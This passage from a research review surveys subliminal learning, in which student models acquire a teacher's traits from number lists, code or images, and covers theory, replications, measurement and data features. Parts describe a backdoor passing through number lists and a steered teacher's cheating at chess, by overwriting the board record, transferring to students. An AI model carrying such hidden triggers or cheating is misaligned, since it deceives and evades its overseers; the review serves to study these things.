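measures how far training on image $n$ shifts the activations on image $x$. It is an entire matrix, with an entry for every pair of hidden units.

Now suppose that the teacher takes one step of size $\eta$ on a digit $x$. Let $c$ be the correction that this step seeks in the class outputs, upward for the right digit and downward for the others. The step also changes the teacher's activations on a noise image $n$, and so moves its extra outputs there by $\eta\,W_e K(n,x) W_c^\top c$. The student still has the starting weights, so this is exactly its error on the extra outputs. When it takes a step of size $\alpha$ to reduce the error, its activations on the digit change too, and its class outputs move by

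$$\Delta z = \alpha\eta\,M M^\top c, \qquad M = W_c\,K(x,n)\,W_e^\top.$$

The matrix $M$ plays the part that the coupling $k$ played in the two-weight model. $M^\top$ turns the teacher's correction on the digit into a change in its extra outputs on noise, and $M$ turns that change into a correction to the student's class outputs. The student's correction agrees with the teacher's because

$$c \cdot \Delta z = \alpha\eta\,\lVert M^\top c\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

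This product is never negative, which makes $MM^\top$ a positive semi-definite matrix. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the student's $M$ differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds, as in the two-weight model.

Li and colleagues tested the path through the hidden layers in a smaller network, with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 extra outputs. An ordinary student reached 75.2% accuracy. A student with both heads frozen, so that only the hidden layer could learn, reached 73.1%. When they instead froze the hidden layer and trained only the extra head, accuracy necessarily stayed at the untrained network's 8.4%, because the extra head doesn't affect the class outputs.

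### The number of extra outputs and the choice of images

The matrix $M$ has one column for each extra output. With three extra outputs, $MM^\top$ has a rank of at most three, so a single noise image can pass on at most three independent corrections to the ten class outputs. Li and colleagues conclude that the number of extra outputs limits what the student can learn. In their experiments, accuracy rose sharply between one and ten extra outputs, then levelled off, with a maximum of about 83%. In *zroe1's shortform*, a pseudonymous forum writer reports a similar pattern in the weights of an MNIST student's last hidden layer, where the number of principal components clearly above the untrained level roughly matched the number of extra outputs.

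But the limit applies to each noise image separately. Because $K(x,n)$ changes with $n$, different images can pass on different corrections, and the sum over many images can have a higher rank than any single term. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, varied the number of outputs and the number of images separately. With a single extra output, accuracy rose to about 83% as they added noise images, then declined. With the number of noise images fixed at 1,000 per pass, adding outputs raised accuracy only to about 29%. More images can therefore largely make up for having few outputs.

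Li and colleagues also use the kernel to explain why noise works better than real images. If $K(x,n)$ is close to zero, training on $n$ barely changes the model's output on the digit $x$, and nothing transfers. They argue that noise keeps the kernel away from zero because it varies in every direction in pixel space, whereas structured images cover only a few directions. In their tests, uniform and Gaussian noise gave the highest accuracy, followed by real MNIST digits. Shuffled-pixel digits and a single constant image did worse still or failed.

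The argument fits the constant image well but the real digits poorly. The test images are also digits, so training on digits should affect them at least as much as training on noise does. Madl's cosine explains the result for real digits better because it depends on the direction of the whole update. Noise with a large constant component, which shifts the brightness of the whole image, produced large gradients but little transfer. Real digits also share many features, such as empty borders, so part of their update may similarly contribute little to transfer.

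Students trained on high-pass noise, which contains only fine detail, reached 82.5% accuracy, close to the 81.5% predicted from the cosine measured before training. Madl had expected this noise to transfer poorly because digits are smooth shapes.

When Brockers and colleagues used a convolutional network as the student, they switched from independent random pixels to Perlin noise, which forms smooth random patterns. Convolutional layers detect local structure, and independent pixels do not activate them reliably.

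### Where the one-step guarantee weakens

The guarantee doesn't hold at every later step. Kitkana and Arora measured a negative cosine between the two gradients on about 22% of steps, so on those steps the distillation gradient pushed against the trait. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern over 1,500 steps by measuring how far each step moved the class outputs in the direction that lowers the digit loss. The movement was noisy but persistently positive with shared starting weights, and stayed near zero with different ones.

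To explain the noise, Li and colleagues extend their formula to a teacher that has trained for many steps. For a given digit $x$, they divide the student's change into three parts:

- The teacher's steps on $x$ itself contribute a term of the form $MM^\top$, which keeps its guaranteed sign.
- The Jacobian drifts as the weights change, which adds an error to that term.
- The teacher's steps on all other images contribute terms without a guaranteed sign.

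They treat the drift and the contributions from other images as noise that averages to zero, leaving the guaranteed term to build up.

This cannot be the full explanation, because researchers measure accuracy on test images that the teacher never trained on. The teacher took no steps on a test image $x$, so the guaranteed term is zero, and whatever the student learns about $x$ must come from the teacher's steps on other images. Many of those images show the same digit, and the steps on them push the class outputs the right way, so they contribute signal as well as noise. The more general argument from the previous section avoids this problem, since a student that moves toward the teacher's weights should also come to share what the teacher learned about unfamiliar digits.

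That argument assumes that the teacher moved only a short distance. Madl tested the approximation by comparing the student's actual first update with the one the linear theory predicts from $\Delta$. The cosine between them was 0.98 when the teacher had moved little and fell to 0.87 as it moved further. The theory is therefore most accurate for brief training.

Brockers and colleagues found a more severe failure when they widened the last hidden layer, even though teacher and student always started with identical weights. As the layer widened, the teacher's accuracy rose quickly and stayed high, but the student's rose at first and then collapsed at very large widths. The main cause was the student's extra head, which is trained along with the hidden layers. With $N$ noise images and a layer of width $d$, the part of the head's gradient that keeps it aligned with the teacher's head grows like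 $N$, while the noise perpendicular to that part grows like $\sqrt{dN}$. In a wide enough layer, the noise rotates the head away from the teacher's. The student then fits the extra outputs with hidden activations that its class head misclassifies. Freezing the extra head made the decline much slower, but some of it remained even with both heads frozen.

The choice of optimizer matters less in these networks. Kitkana and Arora used Adam, but Blank and colleagues obtained transfer with plain gradient descent. The relationship Madl found between the cosine and accuracy also held with plain gradient descent.

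### Which starting weights have to match

Li and colleagues call shared initialization a strict prerequisite, citing a student that reached only 9.5% accuracy when its teacher had started from different weights. Madl likewise found accuracy at chance when the teacher came from a different seed. In both experiments, the teacher's hidden layers and both of its heads started from different weights than the student's.

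Brockers and colleagues tested these parts separately by giving the student new random weights in one part at a time. The accuracies below come from different set-ups, so their exact values can't be compared.

| What differed at the start | Student accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2% | Li and colleagues |
| Hidden layer and both heads | 9.5% | Li and colleagues |
| Class head only | 10% on average | Brockers and colleagues |
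| Extra head only | Far below the shared-start result | Brockers and colleagues |
| Hidden layers only, in the most favourable set-up | 96.8% | Brockers and colleagues |

A different class head is enough to eliminate the effect. This head gets no gradient while the student trains on the extra outputs, so it keeps its random weights. Brockers and colleagues prove that the student's accuracy then averages exactly one in ten. Random initialization is equally likely to produce the rows of the head in any order, so even a student with perfect hidden activations is equally likely to give a digit any of the ten labels. An individual student can still exceed 20% by luck. Mismatched class heads alone would therefore explain Li and colleagues' 9.5%, so that result is weak evidence about whether the hidden layers need to match.

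Brockers and colleagues show that transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to start with the same hidden layers. When they randomized one or both hidden layers and kept the heads the same, transfer became less efficient but recovered with enough extra outputs. Transfer also worked when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or was a convolutional network. However, the student needed roughly the same capacity as the teacher. Students with a very narrow first layer could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, and students with a very wide one fitted the particular noise images without generalizing.

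In their most favourable set-up, they gave the student new random hidden layers, 500 extra outputs and five million noise images, and froze the student's extra head and the teacher's class head. The student reached 96.82% and the teacher 96.86%, so the gap between Li and colleagues' best students and their teachers is not inevitable.

More extra outputs help because they carry more information about the teacher's last hidden layer. That layer has 256 units, so 500 different outputs computed from it determine all 256 activations. A student that reproduces every output with the same extra head must have the same activations as the teacher, at least on noise. If this agreement extends to digits, an identical class head will give identical answers. The 500-output run is thus closer to copying the teacher's last hidden layer than to picking up a faint trace. Ten extra outputs cover only about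 4% of the layer's dimensions, so the student recovers a correspondingly weaker version of the teacher's signal.

These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' kernel, but not with their conclusion. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, $K(x,n)$ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. The entry for a unit is $x \cdot n + 1$ if both images activate that unit, and zero otherwise. Two networks with different random hidden layers have different active units, but the non-zero entries have the same value in both. In a wide layer the differences mostly average out, so $M$ is close to a multiple of $W_c W_e^\top$ in each network. If the heads are the same, the teacher's and student's couplings mostly agree, and a trait can pass between the models without a shared hidden layer.

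Starting the student's hidden layers with the same weights as the teacher's can also make up for some mismatch in the extra head. That head trains along with the rest of the student, and Brockers and colleagues found that after a moderate disturbance it moved part of the way back toward the teacher's. They conclude that the student must share either the hidden layers' starting weights or the extra head with the teacher, and must share both to perform well. Their own 96.8% run contradicts the claim that good performance requires both. In every case, the class heads must also be compatible.

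### The rank of the student's update

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA at different ranks, using three extra outputs and tuning the learning rate for every setting. With enough noise images, accuracy increased up to about rank 16 and then levelled off. With fewer images, accuracy fell again at high ranks. Full fine-tuning needed more images than low-rank training to reach the same accuracy.

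Students thus benefited from far more than three directions, although they had only three extra outputs to match. This is further evidence that different noise images can supply different directions. The teacher's own weight change determined the useful rank. Up to rank 16, the student's accuracy followed that of the teacher with its weight change reduced to the same rank. When Feng and colleagues restricted the teacher's update to a chosen rank, student accuracy stopped increasing near that rank.

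In language models, by contrast, rank 1 transferred a favourite animal best. Feng and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the complexity of the trait. Telling ten digits apart takes a change of about rank ten or more, whereas a pretrained model may need to change in only one or two directions to prefer cats. Beyond that, additional rank gives the student more ways to fit accidental features of its training data. The MNIST results support this explanation, since students of a rank-1 teacher did about equally well at all low ranks, worse at high ranks, and worst with full fine-tuning.

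### From extra outputs to words

The digit experiment shows that training on meaningless outputs can pass on a complex ability, and that weak alignment between gradients is enough for this to happen. The MNIST student receives the teacher's exact outputs for every image, a form of soft-label distillation, so the experiment does not show how much would transfer to a student that sees only sampled text. It also does not cover prompted teachers.

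Madl identifies two further assumptions that need not hold in realistic distillation: random starting weights and extra outputs separate from the task. Random weights seem to matter less, since the cosine still predicted accuracy when teacher and student shared a network with some prior training. The assumption of separate outputs is harder to dismiss, because in a language model one vocabulary layer produces both the numbers in the training data and the answers about animals. Brockers and colleagues propose that number tokens could act as the extra head and animal tokens as the class head. If so, transfer should depend on how similar the two models' vocabulary layers are, even when their other layers differ. They did not test this in a language model.

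The changes inside the student may also be of a different kind from those in language models. A steering vector acts like a change in the biases, so Blank and colleagues froze the digit classifier's weight matrices and trained only its biases. The student's accuracy stayed close to 10%.

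## Language-model experiments with numbers, code and reasoning text

Cloud and colleagues ran their main language-model experiments on GPT-4.1 through an OpenAI fine-tuning service that no longer exists, according to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026). Nief and colleagues note that the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but that in the open model Qwen2.5-7B only preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes passed from one model to another. OpenAI never disclosed how the service trained models, so the reason for this difference remains unknown.

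Besides the usual control students, Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on number lists from teachers prompted to love a different animal from the one being tested. For all but one or two animals, these students almost never named the tested animal. A teacher's animal prompt therefore does more than make the student more likely to talk about animals in general.

A control student matters even more when the teacher is misaligned, because narrow fine-tuning can itself make a model behave badly. Feng and colleagues cite a model that became broadly misaligned after being trained to write insecure code. A student's harmful answers therefore count as transfer only if a control student gives fewer of them. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations, the most obvious way for the data to convey misalignment through meaning, but subtler associations may remain.

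Code and reasoning text, which also passed on traits in the original experiments, can carry more meaning than number lists, so they need more filtering. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B teachers solve school mathematics problems, kept the solutions with correct answers, and cut every sentence that mentioned the trait. They had other teachers complete Python programs without comments, and excluded any program that named the trait. Both kinds of data shifted the students' preferences. After training on the mathematics solutions, an animal's probability rose about three times as much when the teacher favoured a related animal as when it favoured an unrelated one. For colours and Python code, the ratio was nearly six.

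### Which traits pass in open models

Later experiments found the effect in open models, but their results differ on which animal preferences transfer. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested ten animals in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. Transfer was strongest in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. But Qwen students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the control student did.

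Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. The Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher prompted to love Trump named him in about 78%. Preferences also passed when teachers continued chess openings instead of number lists, though less strongly. The filter checked only move notation, and the models rarely wrote fully legal continuations, so noise in the data may explain part of the weaker effect.

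Other groups report different failures in Qwen2.5-7B. Blank and colleagues found no transfer of a preference for frogs, giraffes, rabbits or raccoons, the same animals for which they could not induce a preference with a steering vector. A preference for peacocks did not transfer after two passes over the data but did after ten. Nief and colleagues found no effect for dolphins, and Cloud and colleagues had found none for kangaroos or leopards.

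Preferences for most of these animals transferred once the training settings changed. Feng and colleagues used LoRA at rank 1, tuned the learning rate, and obtained transfer for dogs, dolphins, kangaroos, frogs and rabbits, but not reliably for leopards. For each animal they reported the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, often from a single run. This favours positive results, although the leopard students went through the same selection and stayed close to the untrained model. Part of the disagreement with Blank and colleagues may come from the measure, because Feng and colleagues counted mentions of the animal in everyday answers, whereas Blank and colleagues asked about preferences directly. Either way, a failed run is weak evidence that a preference for an animal cannot transfer.

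The same caution applies to whole models. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that Ministral's resistance may show how to avoid the effect, but they trained all their students at one LoRA rank and one learning rate. Llama 3.1 8B also has a reputation for resistance, and Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer for cats, eagles or wolves even when they varied the rank. Zhao and Zhong measured probabilities in Llama instead of counting sampled answers, and found that a city's probability rose almost twice as much when the teacher loved another city in the same region as when it loved one elsewhere. The two findings are compatible because a rare answer stays rare after its probability doubles.

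Results also depend on which examples the teacher happens to generate. Nief and colleagues generated six datasets for each setting with different random seeds. The choice of dataset explained most of the variation between students, and the training seed explained much less. This weakens the results of van der Weijden and colleagues, who trained five students for each trait but gave all five the same 10,000 examples. Students trained on the same sample can agree closely because of chance features of that sample, so new lists from the elephant teacher might well give a different result.

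### How measurement can mislead

The simplest measure searches the student's answers for the animal's name, so it misses answers that name a similar animal. Nief and colleagues report that students of wolf teachers often gave "wolverine" as their favourite, and students of dragonfly teachers often liked bees. Feng and colleagues match whole words, which prevents a different error, counting "dragonfly" as "dragon".

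A student may also stop answering in the expected form. Feng and colleagues' students that answered "Qwen" to the one-word question would score zero on it, even though they had acquired the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues had another model sort the answers and found that Qwen students of animal teachers named a single animal in only about 50% of answers, compared with about 99% for the control students. Students of politician teachers, however, refused to name a favourite less often than the untrained model and the control students, which refused in 20–25% of cases. Part of the rise for politicians could therefore come from fewer refusals, but a change of that size cannot account for a jump to 78%.

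Whether a trait shows up in testing can depend heavily on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on a cat teacher's lists under Qwen's default prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. When tested under the same prompt, the student named cats in 39% of answers, up from 9.5% before training. It did so in only 2.6% of answers with no system prompt and 1.0% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing raised a wolf teacher's transfer from 21% to 66%, but cut the cat student's figure to 0.7%. An experimenter who tests under a different prompt from the one used in training could easily miss the transfer.

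Feng and colleagues recommend combining direct questions with everyday requests. As a third measure, they give the student the start of a sentence, such as "My favorite animal is the", and record the probability of the animal as the next word. This needs no sampling and can detect a shift before it shows up in the student's answers, but it can also make a tiny effect look large. Researchers often report changes in probability in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. A gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, and a gain of five nats multiplies it by about 150. Even after a five-nat gain, an answer that began at one in a million would almost never appear.

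### Students that acquire a related trait

Counting "wolverine" as a failure assumes that a student should acquire exactly its teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong tested this assumption with 30 colours, 30 animals and 30 cities. They trained a separate student for each teacher and measured how much the log-probability of each of the 30 possible answers had risen compared with the untrained model. They repeated this in 30 conditions, covering five models and several kinds of data. The teacher and student always shared the same base model.

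In every condition, traits related to the teacher's gained more on average than unrelated ones, by 0.03 to 5.8 nats. Zhao and Zhong used the same groups of related traits throughout, such as shades of red or cities in one region, although they had introduced the colour groups only to display the results.

The teacher's own trait gained the most in about a quarter of the 900 cases, far more often than the one in thirty we would expect if the teacher's preference made no difference. In the other 678 cases, some other trait gained more.

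The student of a teacher that loved vermilion is an extreme case. Vermilion's probability ended up only 0.16 nats above the control student's, while red gained 10.9 nats and scarlet 6.2. Among the 30 colours Zhao and Zhong compared, scarlet ended up with a probability of 83%, red 17% and vermilion about 0.001%. An experimenter who looked only for "vermilion" would have missed a large change in the student.

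The count of 678 probably overstates how often students acquire a neighbouring trait. Training on number lists shifts many answers regardless of the teacher's trait. Early in training, the probability of blue, which was high in the untrained model, fell in the students of 29 of the 30 colour teachers. Zhao and Zhong removed such shared shifts before comparing groups, but not before ranking individual traits. A colour that rises in every student can therefore outrank the teacher's colour without being related to it. They also trained only one student per teacher in each condition, so results for individual pairs of traits are less certain than the pattern across groups.

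They then prompted teachers to love two colours at once. When the two prompts pushed the model's activations in opposing directions, the student's preference for one colour often rose above the control and its preference for the other fell below it, even though the teacher had been prompted to love both. This happened with 58% of such pairs, compared with 22% of pairs whose prompts pushed in similar directions.

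### Skills, a backdoor and cheating at chess

A short prompt can make a model favor owls but cannot teach it a new skill. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether subliminal learning can do so by giving teacher models four more complex traits. The students started from the same base models as their teachers, all from the Qwen family.

| Trait | Student's training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
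|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network (share of variance explained) | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 ordinary answers, soft labels | 0.27 for a linear formula | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters (accuracy) | 11,000 ordinary answers, hard labels | 26.6% for control students | 44.1% | 97.6% |
| Answering in French after a female name | About 90,000 number lists, soft labels | 0% after a male name or no name | 23.5% | 95.5% |
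| Trying to cheat at chess | 100,000 number lists, soft labels | 10.9% for the untrained model, at most 7.3% for control students | 58.3% | Nearly all games |

The first skill was to predict the output of a small neural network with 420 random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. The filter removed every digit and every task-related word from both the text and the soft labels. The student still predicted the network's output better than the best linear formula did, so it must have learned something about the nonlinear part of the network. Results were similar but weaker for two other random networks.

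This is strong evidence against a semantic explanation, because the weights came from a random number generator and no human text associates any word with them. Prompting didn't produce the skill either. With 128 worked examples in its prompt, the untrained model did slightly worse than if it had always given the average answer.

However, the skill passed only through soft labels. A student trained on text sampled from the same teacher learned to reply with four whole numbers, which the untrained model almost never did, but its answers explained none of the variance.

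The ability to count letters did pass from teacher to student through sampled text. The untrained model counted letters with 27.3% accuracy. Training on the teacher's ordinary answers raised this to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when Dubiński and colleagues restricted LoRA to the attention layers of both models. The best system-prompt instruction they tried reached only 29.8%. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and also found that students counted better than controls. Because the training data was ordinary prose, removing words about counting and spelling rules out semantic traces less firmly than a filter that leaves only numbers.

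The third trait was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Here the behaviour was answering in French and the trigger was a female name. A student had to learn both, although the number lists contained neither names nor French. The students' soft labels covered only the 29 tokens that occur in valid lists, so they could not have included even small probabilities for French words. The students also answered in French 20.2% of the time when given female names that their teachers had not seen in training.

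The effect varied from 15.0% to 38.8% across three runs. Transfer was more likely in this experiment because Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher. With sampled text, they needed 50 times as many lists, and the best checkpoint answered in French on 17.0% of prompts with a female name. Two checkpoints later, the rate had fallen to 8.5%.

The chess experiment comes closest to misalignment. The model plays against an engine in an environment where it can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. Dubiński and colleagues searched for a steering vector that made the teacher cheat, then trained three students on number lists from the steered teacher. The students won 43.2% of their games. Control students trained on numbers from an unsteered model, or from teachers steered in random directions, cheated no more than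 the untrained model. The cheating therefore doesn't come from a general loss of good behaviour during training on numbers.

Each chess student played only 64 games, so its cheating rate has a standard error of about six percentage points, but the gap between the students and the controls is many times larger. It is less clear how often a comparable trait would pass by accident, because the search had selected the teacher's vector for successful cheating and the untrained model already cheated in about one game in ten. Training therefore strengthened an existing tendency. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that complex traits can pass, and say they do not know why transfer is strong in some settings and weak in others.

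### From number lists to images

Amjith and colleagues tested whether a trait acquired from numbers would show up in pictures. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images. As the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image, it also converts the user's request into the internal representation that the generator turns into a picture. They trained students on number lists from teachers with a favourite, then replaced the encoder with each student and left the rest of the generator unchanged.

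With a cat student as the encoder, the request "My favorite cute creature." produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model (95% interval 3.7 to 14.6). Owl, leopard, lion and tiger students produced their own animals 4 to 8 points more often, or slightly more, each on a request that suited the animal, such as "A spotted animal." for the leopard. On a request that favoured neither cats nor lions, cat students produced more cats but not more lions. In a second run, cat and owl students produced their animal 8.3 points more often than control students, and the difference was positive for all five training seeds.

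Favourite colours, patterns and art styles barely changed the pictures, even though the students had acquired these traits. Their internal representations of unrelated photographs moved towards the trait, as the animal students' did. Amjith and colleagues attribute the difference to how the generator uses the request. The colour of a dress depends mainly on the representation of the word "dress", whereas training on numbers shifts the representations of all the words in roughly the same way. Such a shift can change which animal the generator draws, but not the colour of an object. The evidence for effects on images is therefore limited to a few animals in one generator, and those effects are small.

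Students may acquire a tendency to bring up cats rather than a preference for them. Most studies use teachers that love something, so their results cannot distinguish the two. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on lists from teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. They also produced more pictures of cats, whether the request was for a loved animal or a hated one. But the teacher's attitude mattered for the colour crimson. Students of crimson-hating teachers named it as their favourite in only 3% of answers, compared with 65% for students of crimson-loving teachers. All these students trained on sampled lists, and Amjith and colleagues suggest that soft labels might pass on the teacher's attitude more consistently.

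## Which features of the generated data carry the trait

Only a few features of a list of numbers could carry a trait: which numbers it contains, how often each occurs, their order, and the prompt they follow. Researchers test which of these matter by removing one feature, or leaving some of the numbers out of the training loss, and measuring how much of the trait still transfers.

### Entangled tokens

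Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model's output layer ties certain numbers to certain animals, an effect called token entanglement. Hadley and Gultepe give "owl" and "087" as an example.

The last layer of a language model produces a vector $h$ at each position, and the logit of token $i$ is the inner product $u_i \cdot h$, where $u_i$ is a fixed vector for that token. Pythia-160M computes 50,304 logits from a vector with only 768 entries, so it cannot set them all independently. This limit is known as the softmax bottleneck. If an owl prompt moves $h$ a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction of $u_{\text{owl}}$, the logit of "087" changes by

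$$\epsilon\, u_{087}\cdot u_{\text{owl}}.$$

When this inner product is positive, "087" becomes more likely along with "owl". The filter removes any owls from the teacher's lists but leaves the extra 087s. Training on them moves the student's $h$ towards $u_{087}$, which raises the logit of "owl" because the inner product is the same in both directions. The inner product is the coupling $k$ from the two-weight model, here in the output layer.

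A single pair of tokens would have little effect, so transferring the trait would take many entangled numbers. Suppose the vectors for "owl" and "087" each have length 1 and their inner product is 0.1. A prompt that raises the teacher's logit for "owl" by 2 then raises its logit for "087" by 0.2, so the teacher writes 087 about 22% more often. A student that matches this increase raises its own logit for "owl" by only 0.02.

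Later experiments showed that the effect does not depend on such pairs. Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer when they trained students only on tokens not entangled with the animal. Hadley and Gultepe report that transfer in the same work did not require the teacher to draw its tokens at random. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best from a teacher that always writes its most probable token, even though this hides most small shifts in probability, such as a 22% increase for a rare number.

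Blank and colleagues also object that entanglement should make the animal's name more likely in every context, whereas a student that loves cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the teacher's animal rose by between 0.29 and 0.47 on questions about preferences, but by only 0.018 after openings such as "Two plus two is". Their result is weaker evidence, because when a word's probability starts near zero, even a large rise in its logit barely changes that probability. Amjith and colleagues' image experiments also complicate the objection, since their cat students produced more cats even when asked for a hated animal.

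Tokenization further limits what token entanglement can explain. Preferences pass between Qwen models even though Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits. It has no token for "087", so its number lists contain only ten digit tokens that could be entangled with an animal.

### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues proposed that divergence tokens carry the trait instead. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) describe the observation behind this proposal in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* When teachers with different favourite animals always write their most probable token, their datasets are nearly identical. The divergence tokens are at the few positions where the teachers would write different tokens. An experimenter can find them by running the same text through several teachers and comparing their predictions.

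Schrodi and colleagues then masked these tokens, keeping them in the student's input but leaving them out of its loss. Weckbecker and colleagues report that this masking largely suppressed transfer, while Nief and colleagues report that it eliminated transfer.

Part of this result follows from the definition when teachers always write their most probable token. If a cat teacher and a dog teacher write the same digit after the same text, both students receive the same gradient from it, so the digit cannot favour cats over dogs. This argument fails when teachers sample tokens at random. Both teachers might rank 5 first but give it different probabilities, and their lists would reflect that difference even though the position is not divergent.

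Weckbecker and colleagues tested divergence tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and OLMo-3-7B, with three target animals for each model. About 10% of the tokens were divergent. The researchers trained some students only on these tokens and others on an equal number of non-divergent ones. The gap between the two groups was generally larger than when they ranked tokens by gradient-based estimates of influence, but divergence tokens worked less well in OLMo. Choosing whole lists by how many divergence tokens they contained worked much less well than choosing individual tokens. The signal seems to be spread thinly over many lists.

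The tokens that matter may be an even smaller group than the divergence tokens. For a dog preference in Qwen, the tenth of tokens with the highest estimated influence produced the full effect, although it included only 20% of the divergence tokens. For most animals, the most influential non-divergent tokens did not reproduce the effect. If that also holds for dogs in Qwen, most of the effect comes from the divergence tokens in that top tenth, which are about 2% of all tokens.

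The choice of teachers affects which tokens count as divergent. If every animal prompt changes a digit in the same way, the teachers agree at that position, so the token does not count as divergent even though the prompts altered it. Blank and colleagues also point out that identifying divergence tokens locates the signal but does not explain how it changes the student.

The best sampling temperature also varies with the trait. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for eagles, unlike one for cats, transferred better at higher temperatures. They suggest that when the teacher gives one divergent digit a high probability, always choosing that digit conveys the most, but when the probability is spread over several digits, sampling at random conveys more.

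### Frequency and order

A trait could change how often a teacher writes each number, or only when it writes each one. Cloud and colleagues tested this in GPT-4.1 nano by shuffling a teacher's numbers across all its replies, and Schrodi and colleagues did the same in Qwen and Gemma. Shuffling preserves how often each number appears but destroys the order of the numbers and the match between reply and prompt. As Tang and colleagues recount, transfer fell sharply in all three models, and both the Cloud and Schrodi groups concluded that the signal lies in the structure of the sequences.

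Tang and colleagues got a different result in small base models, which had no chat training. They counted how often each number came first in a fine-tuned teacher's replies. They then took replies from the untuned model and replaced every number with an independent draw from these frequencies. The new numbers had no relation to the prompt or to one another, yet they kept 40–92% of the transfer across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M. For dogs in the original version, students gave the animal a probability of 0.730 after training on the teacher's own lists, 0.459 after training on the synthetic ones and 0.011 after training on the untuned model's lists. The synthetic lists therefore kept

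$$\frac{0.459-0.011}{0.730-0.011}\approx 62\%$$

of the transfer. In four OLMo-1B models with a preference for elephants, the figure was only 5–36%.

Transfer depends on which numbers are common, not just on how uneven their distribution is. Tang and colleagues also reassigned the frequencies at random among numbers of the same length, so that a different number became the most common but the distribution stayed just as uneven. In five of six comparisons, transfer fell almost to the level of the controls. Transfer was also weaker when one synthetic number was followed by nine from the untuned model than when the synthetic number appeared alone.

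Both sets of results can be true because a trait can change a teacher's numbers in two ways. Let $p_0$ be the untuned model's probabilities and $p_T$ the teacher's, and let $x$ be everything that comes before the number $n$. Then

$$\log\frac{p_T(n\mid x)}{p_0(n\mid x)} = \log\frac{p_T(n)}{p_0(n)} + \log\frac{p_T(n\mid x)/p_T(n)}{p_0(n\mid x)/p_0(n)}.$$

The first term on the right is the change in the number's overall frequency, and the second is the change in how the number depends on its context. Shuffled and synthetic lists keep only the first.

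Suppose the untuned model has a 10% chance of writing a 7 after any prompt. One teacher raises this to 12% for every prompt. Another raises it to 14% for half of the prompts and lowers it to 6% for the rest. Shuffling preserves the first teacher's signal but erases the second's, because the second teacher still writes a 7 in 10% of cases overall.

The Pythia teachers also had little order to lose. Their fine-tuning examples consisted of an animal's name followed by a marker that ends the text, and this apparently taught them to stop early. The five teachers behind the 40–92% range wrote on average only 1.0–1.2 numbers per reply, whereas the synthetic replies contained about ten. Students therefore saw far more draws from the teacher's frequencies than in the original data, which makes the headline range hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues ran fairer comparisons for the dog preference at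 three points in Pythia-160M's pretraining:

| Share of transfer that synthetic lists kept | 115,000 steps | 125,000 steps | 143,000 steps (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About ten numbers per reply | 111% | 101% | 62% |
| One number per reply, like the teachers' own | 61% | 63% | 29% |
| About ten numbers per reply, from twelve teachers that wrote longer replies | 47% | 54% | 11% |

In the final model, frequencies alone preserved only 11% of the transfer from teachers that wrote longer replies. This result is much closer to the earlier shuffling results than the headline range suggests.

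Reply length only partly explains how much of the transfer the synthetic lists keep. With every teacher recipe, replies were longer at 125,000 steps than at 143,000, yet the synthetic lists kept more of the transfer at 125,000. When Tang and colleagues combined teachers and students from different points in pretraining, the share kept ranged from 28% to 129% depending on the teacher, but only from 76% to 92% depending on the student, excluding the earliest students. How much of the signal lies in frequencies therefore depends mainly on the teacher, and it changes even within a single pretraining run.

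The strong OLMo teachers also wrote mostly one number per reply, so the order of numbers within a reply cannot explain their low figures. Their synthetic lists mainly lost the link between the number and the prompt, which already contained 10–20 example numbers. This link matters in Pythia as well. When Tang and colleagues removed the example numbers from the students' training prompts but kept the teachers' replies, average transfer after ten passes over the data fell from 0.281 to 0.134. The Pythia and OLMo experiments used different animals and training settings, so they do not show whether one model family relies more on frequencies than the other.

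### Random numbers without a teacher

An experimenter can give a student a preference without a teacher by choosing which numbers the student trains on. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used lists of uniform random numbers from 0 to 999. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on about 20,000 lists, then used this student's gradients to estimate how strongly training on each number pushed it towards naming a chosen animal over 16 others. Finally, they trained new students from the original model on the same lists with some of the numbers masked.

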